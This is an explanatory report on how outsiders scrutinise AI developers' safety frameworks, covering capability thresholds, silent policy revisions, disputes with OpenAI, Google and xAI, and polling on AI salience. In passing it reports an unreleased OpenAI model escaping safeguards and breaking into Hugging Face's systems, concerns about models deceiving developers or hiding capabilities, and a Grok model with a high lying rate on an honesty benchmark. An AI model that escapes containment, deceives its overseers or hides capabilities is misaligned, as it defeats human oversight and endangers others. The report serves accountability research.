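# Public and political scrutiny of AI companies' safety frameworks

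## What safety frameworks are and who can hold companies to them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that develops the most capable AI models (a "frontier developer") sets out how it will assess and limit the risk that those models contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The documents differ a good deal, but under most of them, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will take certain precautions before it goes further. The level of ability that triggers the precautions is called a capability threshold, and the precautions are called safeguards. Examples of safeguards are security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that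 make up a trained model) and filters that block requests for help with a weapon.

The companies wrote their safety frameworks themselves, before any law required them to. How far a framework constrains a company therefore depends partly on whether outsiders read it, whether they check the company's conduct against it, and whether the company faces consequences for weak wording or a breach. For most of the frameworks' history, few people outside a small circle of specialists took part in this scrutiny.

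### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It then sets two levels of ability that would make such harm more likely. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

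Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available software around it, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group considers all the evidence, not just the scores, and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

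If the group finds that the model is at High, OpenAI must have strong security controls during development and protections against misuse before outside customers get access. If its own staff will use the model on a large scale, it also needs protections against the model pursuing harmful goals on its own. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, pairs each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. For major releases, the company has committed to publishing its test results and reasoning, with any redactions it thinks necessary. Developers usually do this in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

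OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would suffice at the Critical level. If a model reached that level, the company committed to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before that happened.

The gap became a practical matter in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described the assessment as preliminary, paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.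 Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Astra evidence and a recent security incident had made work on monitoring and containment more urgent. The same day, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

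At that stage, a reader of the April 2025 framework could have asked whether "cannot rule out" amounts to reaching the threshold, which the framework leaves to the advisory group to decide. The framework does call for extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the measures that Help Net Security listed look like an attempt to provide them. But pausing the less secure work is a smaller step than halting development, and the difference would have mattered a lot if the group had formally found that the model had reached Critical.

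### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should cover: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue development, which protections the developer needs, how it will test for early warnings, whether it is prepared to pause if its protections are not keeping up with capabilities, and how others can verify that it follows the policy. METR hoped that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule under which development stops only when tests find a danger that the company cannot contain.

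METR also acknowledged that under its own proposal, careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore proposed an exemption for a company that judged its competitors' conduct unacceptably risky and had exhausted other remedies. Such a company might in some scenarios continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI later adopted a similar but milder clause. If a competitor releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor. Both exemptions rely on disclosure, which restrains a company only if someone reacts to it.

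Anthropic published its first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry.

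Governments then helped to spread the format. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original signatories committed to publishing a framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. They also agreed to explain what role, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing whether they follow their frameworks.

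Twelve developers had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments but were not on the list. The twelve frameworks also differ in content. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contain deployment safeguards and some provision for accountability, but Cohere's and NVIDIA's focus more on risks in particular domains of use than on catastrophe.

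### Why the theory needs an audience

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original proposal and later joined Anthropic, where he led the development of version 3 of the RSP. He describes three goals. Companies would hurry to prepare safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly tied to safety. Regulators could build on practices that companies had already tried. Routinely linking test results to specific dangers would spread common knowledge about how risky the models were becoming. In his view, none of this required ironclad promises, and a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core aim. Many readers understood the early RSP as such a promise, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

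Pressure through embarrassment works only if someone notices when a company falls short and the company cares that they noticed. METR was counting on such people in 2023, when it predicted that third parties would improve the policies by comparing, criticising and stress-testing them. The other two goals need only a small expert readership. Officials who want to know which safety practices are workable can ask the companies, and something like this did happen, since *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits the frameworks with serving as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

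Karnofsky's best evidence suggests that the audience for a safety framework could be the company's own staff. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) in the area of chemical and biological weapons without something much like the RSP. Much of the pressure in his account was internal. People in departments with different priorities knew that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it. When someone proposed a change to the defences, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update of a published report. In this account, outside readers matter mostly because the company will eventually have to explain itself to them.

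Karnofsky helped to run the project he describes, so his account deserves some skepticism. It also comes from a company where, he believes, many employees care about the risk for its own sake. He expects a framework to have little or no effect on a developer that adopted it mainly to look good, and he expects such a developer to abandon the commitment once it clearly begins to constrain the company. An outside audience matters most for that kind of developer, because few people inside would object to that.

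### Who can scrutinise, and at what cost to the company

Specialists have done most of the reading of these frameworks. METR maintains an index, *Published company policies*, which it hopes will encourage comparison and critique. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A low score does some damage to a company's reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. By the same reasoning, a developer that recruits easily and has no regulator to please can ignore a low score.

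Journalists can report such a finding to people who would never read a 65-criterion assessment. They put pressure on a company mainly by alerting others who have more power over it, and they often rely on specialists, or on the company itself, to tell them what is in its safety framework.

Legislators can call executives to testify, ask for records and turn voluntary promises into legal duties. Regulators and courts can penalise a breach where the law allows it. In California, Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, but they find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The document that matters in court may differ from the one the public has heard of. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under the California law, while OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach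 to the most serious risks.

Customers and investors can put financial pressure on companies. A business that builds a product on another company's model may inherit liability if the safeguards fail, and it can switch to another supplier. Shareholders can sell their shares, but there is little evidence yet of how they would respond to a breach. The nearest case is a precautionary delay. Anthropic, by then a listed company, announced that it would postpone the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the shares were up 8%. A single rise soon after a stock-market debut can have many causes, but it suggests that investors will not always punish a company for slowing down.

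Of the groups that can hold a company to its safety framework, employees know the most about what it does. OpenAI allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations of its framework, and staff can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in 2026 and gave staff a way to ask informally about potential violations of the RSP. Outsiders learn nothing from complaints that stay within these channels, but an employee who resigns publicly or takes evidence to a journalist or regulator gives them information they can use.

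### Attention to AI, to catastrophic risk and to the frameworks

All these people can think hard about AI without considering the frameworks. A voter may worry about jobs or the electricity that data centres use. A senator may fear that a model will help terrorists make a pathogen or will slip out of human control. Neither needs to know that the developer has published a document on such catastrophic risks. If they do hear of it, its mere existence may reassure them, which benefits a company whose document is weak.

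Attention to a framework itself leaves traces that one can look for:

- someone cites the text, meaning a threshold, safeguard or procedure in it and not only its title;
- someone asks whether the company complied with it;
- someone demands a change to it.

Any one of these is enough, but they differ in weight. A question about compliance puts some pressure on the company to answer, while a citation may only repeat a press release.

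The coverage of Astra shows how superficial a citation can be. Axios named the Preparedness Framework and mentioned its critical thresholds, but OpenAI had already made that connection in its announcement. Help Net Security paraphrased the definition of Critical but left out the requirement that the model find flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems, which could affect a close decision. It also listed harmful persuasion among the areas the framework covers, although OpenAI had removed persuasion in April 2025. The reports only just pass the test, because they do refer to what the framework contains.

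*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is an outside reader's review of the April 2025 text. The reader found that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", was particularly worried about the cybersecurity thresholds, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The reader examined the framework closely but had no power to make OpenAI act on these criticisms.

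People often use the word "scrutiny" without making these distinctions. Axios wrote that OpenAI and other developers faced more scrutiny after incidents in which their models had escaped safeguards during testing. One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose a member of Congress writes OpenAI an angry letter about that break-in. If the letter is only about the damage and the danger, it shows attention to AI and perhaps to catastrophic risk. It would show attention to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if the member asked which of the framework's safeguards the company had applied to the model.

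## Why the frameworks are hard to check from outside

A member of Congress who asked which safeguards OpenAI had applied would first have to work out which ones it had promised. That can be difficult because much of the wording in the frameworks is too vague to test, and companies revise the documents without listing every change. When people disagree about what a sentence means, the company that wrote it has usually decided.

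### Commitments that are hard to break

Stelling and colleagues carried out their 65-criterion assessment at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They wanted to know what the twelve frameworks commit each company to do. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. These four areas count equally towards the total. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the matter, and can score up to 100%. A phrase such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores and two more reviewed them. The team published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with it.

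The median company scored 18%. Low scores are not very surprising, because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. The companies' shortfall against their own peers is harder to excuse. A developer that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where combining the best provisions would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which is routine in banking. In risk analysis, even combining the best provisions would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of it for AI.

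To check whether a company is keeping risk at an acceptable level, an outsider has to know what level the company accepts. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining this in a way that others could verify. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. OpenAI put numbers on severe harm but did not specify what likelihood of such harm would be unacceptable. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

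The commitments to stop are often loose too. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It could see a frightening test result and carry on without breaking that commitment. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack or other threat scenario. To check that, an outsider would have to test Meta's model and everyone else's.

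Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses of a framework. A company can use it to experiment, writing down its current approach and changing it as it learns. Flexible wording suits this use, because nobody yet knows which practices work and a rigid rule can distort a company's judgement of the risk. Outsiders can also use a framework to hold the company to account, but flexible wording makes this harder. They cannot verify a promise that leaves the decision to the company, or assess safeguards in advance if the company has only promised to develop them later. If the framework does not make clear who decides, they also have little reason to expect the company to apply it consistently. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current practice suits experimentation better than accountability, but do not say which use is right. Karnofsky, who never thought ironclad promises were necessary, might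 not see this as a failure, but lawmakers who have started to treat the frameworks as commitments have more reason to worry.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careless company with a detailed document will score higher than a careful one with a short document. A company can also earn marks for defining a threshold even if it sets that threshold far too high. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which the company replaced in February 2026.

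### Changes that the announcements leave out

While working on the assessment, Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. For instance, one version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review decisions, but the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Unless a company lists its changes and the reasons for them, they argued, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

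In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how common this is. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about each revision. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions, for a total of nineteen revisions. For five of these, all by Anthropic, the company had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. For ten others, the developer had published a list of changes or a prose explanation. Zhu found no explanation for the remaining four, all by xAI.

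The main analysis covers twelve revisions and 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu looked for each one in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu put new commitments in a separate category. Zhu counted a change as material, rather than as rewording, if it altered at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result.

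Zhu then imagined a reader who sees only the developer's account of the revision. Zhu coded a change as announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Changes were coded as partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but left out the direction or substance, and as silent if the reader would learn nothing about them.

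Two examples show the difference between an announced change and a partially announced one. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its High threshold. In 2026 it weakened this to releasing the model with mitigations, and it listed the change plainly. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and changed this to every twelve months. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu coded the change as partially announced because readers can learn from this wording that the timing has changed, but not that the reviews may now be half as frequent.

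The silent revision rate comes in two forms, depending on how one treats cases like Microsoft's. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number of partially announced ones, then

$$\text{strict rate}=\frac{S+P}{M}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{lenient rate}=\frac{S}{M}.$$

Eight of the twelve revisions had an account to compare with the text. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. That gives a strict rate of 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%, and a lenient rate of 30%. The eight revisions differ a good deal, as these figures from Zhu show:

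| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | list | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | list | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | list | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | list | 81 | 67% | 42% |
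| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | list | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the changes affect central parts of a framework. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. It dropped the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates" as the comparison, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling access for external researchers and governments, kept only a discretionary clause on third-party testing, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. In its first revision, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready. Zhu found no mention of this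 in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower commitment to pause the training of more capable models.

### Whether companies hide the bad news

Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

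The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If those are included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. The difference in how often companies failed to mention changes also almost disappears under the lenient reading, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a strengthening completely as a weakening, but they were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal the weakenings, since the people who write a changelog may simply be more enthusiastic about the new parts of a policy than about the parts they have loosened.

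A company can explain a revision at length without disclosing every change. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0, it published an account of more than 14,000 words. Stelling and colleagues cite this revision as an example of more transparent practice, because Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitment to pause. Yet Zhu counts 58 of the 86 material changes as silent under a strict reading and 27 under a lenient one. The 27 include the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic fully defended the change that most readers cared about, but readers would have had to compare the two versions to find out what else had changed.

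A much smaller revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of the RSP in April 2026, shows how much a redline helps. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found that Anthropic had weakened four, added one and left the other 56 unchanged. The redline marks all five material changes, so the silent revision rate is zero. Zhu then set the redline aside and looked only at the two prose accounts that Anthropic published alongside it, an entry in the version history and a changelog inside the document. These identify three of the changes. The changelog mentions the fourth, which concerns how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but doesn't give its direction. Neither account mentions the fifth, which concerns when an internal model falls within the scope of a Risk Report. Without the redline, the silent revision rate is therefore 40% if the fourth change counts as silent (the strict rate) and 20%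 if it doesn't (the lenient rate).

Even the redline, which contains fifteen edits, does not separate the six purely editorial ones from those that matter. Anthropic does not state anywhere whether the fourth and fifth changes strengthened or weakened the commitment, so a reader has to work that out from the text, as Zhu did. Rules in California and the European Union require developers to explain their revisions, but not to list every changed commitment.

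Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had changed the scope of its version 1.1 in this way, so that it no longer covered a model that matched the most capable existing ones without exceeding them. Anthropic kept a changelog of four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it wrote to meet legal requirements, but it withdrew the first three versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against the texts.

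The study's main weakness is that no second human coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. The other coders were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, which is also a concern because Anthropic's framework accounts for more of the material changes than any other. Two Claude models that had not taken part earlier coded a sample of fifty commitments, not all of which had changed. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change had been announced fell below the level that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partially announced. On that sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's.

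The lenient figure is less reliable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment also lowers the strict figure to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. Nobody has done the same exercise for, say, banks' risk policies, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at summarizing their changes. It seems safe to conclude that a reader who relies on the company's own summary will miss, or only partly learn of, about half or more of what changed.

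### Companies as judges of their own rules

Even when a framework's text is clear enough and has not changed, someone has to decide whether it applies to a particular model. In three disputes, one from August 2025 and two from February 2026, outsiders disagreed with the company about that decision. Much of what is public about these disputes comes from The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that publicly accused the companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the watchdog's side and reports the companies' replies.

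The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex is mainly about how to read a sentence. OpenAI announced in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework requires for High models in large-scale internal use, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do. It pointed to page 29 of the system card, where, according to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

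OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the company said the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

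OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to pursue its own goals, but the reply is weak. If the wording is ambiguous, the critics' reading was at least reasonable. OpenAI also published its clarification with the release that the clarification excused. Gallagher notes that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so its preferred reading makes the safeguards depend on something it cannot measure well.

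In Google's case, the dispute was over what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to running new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. When The Midas Project asked Google a similar question, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied.

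That answer fitted what Google had published earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that helps the model with complex problems, so some of the gain over plain Gemini 3 Pro may have come from the setting rather than the update. But according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google soon corrected its initial answer and said that the better performance did not technically trigger the framework's requirements. It added that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

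A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days the public was using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing is suggestive, but it does not prove that Google broke its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that Google had promised to evaluate but not to publish the results, so it could have run every required test without disclosing any of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the framework's next version, found it clearer about when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model.

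xAI's case should have been the easiest to settle, because the company had committed itself to a number. In its framework of August 2025, xAI made it a condition of deployment that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. About a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. By Gallagher's account, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The sentence that Zhu quotes from the December 2025 version makes the limit a criterion for "system deployment" and contains no exception for coding. Gallagher also argues that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks on its own than in one that only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. Then, in June 2026, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it would judge whether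 each risk was acceptable, and it published no account of the revision.

A company's position is easier to challenge when its framework includes a number, but xAI could still decide which models its number applied to, and later drop it. Each of the three companies interpreted its framework in a way that meant it had complied, and Gallagher points out that there was no independent body to rule on such a dispute before the model was released.

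These problems can arise without bad faith. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's earlier RSP created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced an expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but a company under that kind of pressure is not the best judge of a borderline case.

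### The few who did read

The Midas Project records such cases on a public dashboard called Watchtower. It logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, and publishes longer analyses of apparent violations. Zhu considers Watchtower the closest predecessor of the silent revision study in subject matter, though it does not define a rate or test how reliable its classifications are. Watchtower is better than the study at finding individual cases, and The Midas Project's staff can ask a company about a case while the answer still matters. In the Deep Think dispute, Google told them about the additional safety tests only after a follow-up question.

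Outside scrutiny of a company with hundreds of staff can depend on one person, and it can end when that person moves on. Stein-Perlman, who wrote the critical review of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, ran AI Lab Watch alone, as a website and newsletter that rated AI companies on safety. He published his reactions to Anthropic's first rewrite of the RSP one day after the date on the new version, and his review of OpenAI's rewrite three days after its date. He also examined the companies' tests, and in June 2025 he argued that their evaluation reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. That was still the newsletter's latest post in November, after Google DeepMind and xAI had both issued new versions of their frameworks.

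Stein-Perlman and Stelling and colleagues measured different things, so their results differ. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but Stein-Perlman gave Meta 5% and Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues scored only what a company had explicitly committed to in its framework, where Meta did rather well. Other ratings also consider things like safety research and published test results. A company that does badly on one scale can point to the other, and a journalist without time to read the criteria has little basis for choosing between them.

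A patient monitor without access to a company can establish quite a lot. Anyone can compare two versions of a document, check a published score against a published limit, or notice that a company has released a model without the report it promised. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch on one such case, which anyone who had kept xAI's draft framework could have found without inside information. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final version in August no longer contained them.

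Public evidence is much less useful for showing what happened inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its results hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They argue that outsiders need independent audits with access to non-public information. In the Codex dispute, a monitor could read the sentence about safeguards and find OpenAI's admission on page 29, but could not find out how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model or how closely anyone was watching what it did.

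Monitors also depend on what companies choose to publish, which can make the more open company look worse. The Midas Project could build its case against OpenAI partly because OpenAI had released a detailed system card, whereas Deep Think had no new document to criticise. When Calvin asked about the missing card, he warned of "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks are scrutinised while those that do nothing escape scrutiny.

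In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that experts were again asking, as with Codex in February, whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The framework had not changed since February, and experts still could not determine from it what OpenAI had put in place.

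## Why public concern about AI did not become attention to the frameworks

Only a few specialists took part in the disputes over the wording of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's frameworks, but far more people were worried about AI. In late September 2026, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, AP reported. Loss of control is one of the dangers the frameworks cover. If even a small fraction of those adults had looked up what the companies had promised to do about it, the frameworks would have had many more readers.

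Public concern about AI did not become attention to the frameworks partly because people can worry about something without giving it much thought. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, while salience is how high an issue ranks among the things they think about and vote on. Politicians can usually get away with neglecting a worry that most voters share if hardly anyone votes on it, and a company has even less reason to respond.

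### How the wording changes the answer

The easiest way to measure concern is to name a worry and ask people whether they share it. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, did this when it asked Americans about the pace of AI development, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Someone who had never thought about the pace of AI before the interview could agree as easily as someone who often worried about it.

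To measure an issue's salience, pollsters have to compare it with other issues. The strictest method makes people choose among them. The Argument, an online magazine, asked registered voters for their top two issues, and its director of political data discussed the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A looser method lets people rate each issue separately, so they can call every issue important. AP-NORC used this method in October, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The AP Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in the November midterms, asked how much of a factor an issue had been in their vote, as Boston 25 News reported in *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

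An open question doesn't suggest an answer. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts the people who mention AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". This shows whether people connect AI with extinction without being prompted. It doesn't measure salience, because the question itself brings up extinction, which respondents might otherwise never think about.

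The answers vary enormously with the question:

| What respondents said | Poll (all 2026) | Sample | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | Labow |
| AI is among the most important issues in my vote | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | 35% | EconoTimes |
| AI was a "crucial" factor in my vote | AP Voter Poll, midterm elections | about 100,000 voters | about 25% | Boston 25 News |
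| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 6% | Jain |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction (open question) | Existential Risk Observatory, latest survey | 300 adults | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |

Most of the gap between 6% in June and 35% in October probably comes from the wording of the questions, though some of it may be a real rise, since several alarming incidents happened in between. In the October poll, 85% put the economy among their most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. With AI's 35%, these shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues. An issue can therefore do quite well on such a question even if nobody chooses a candidate because of it.

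PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) shows the same effect within a single survey. About a quarter of voters called AI crucial, but about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did. About one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked AI.

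According to Jain, the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its impact in their own lives. Many of the 27% may also have held the belief only loosely. Someone asked whether extinction is likely may say yes to express general unease rather than to make a forecast. Both explanations could be true, and in either case a company has little to fear from these voters.

### What changed in 2026

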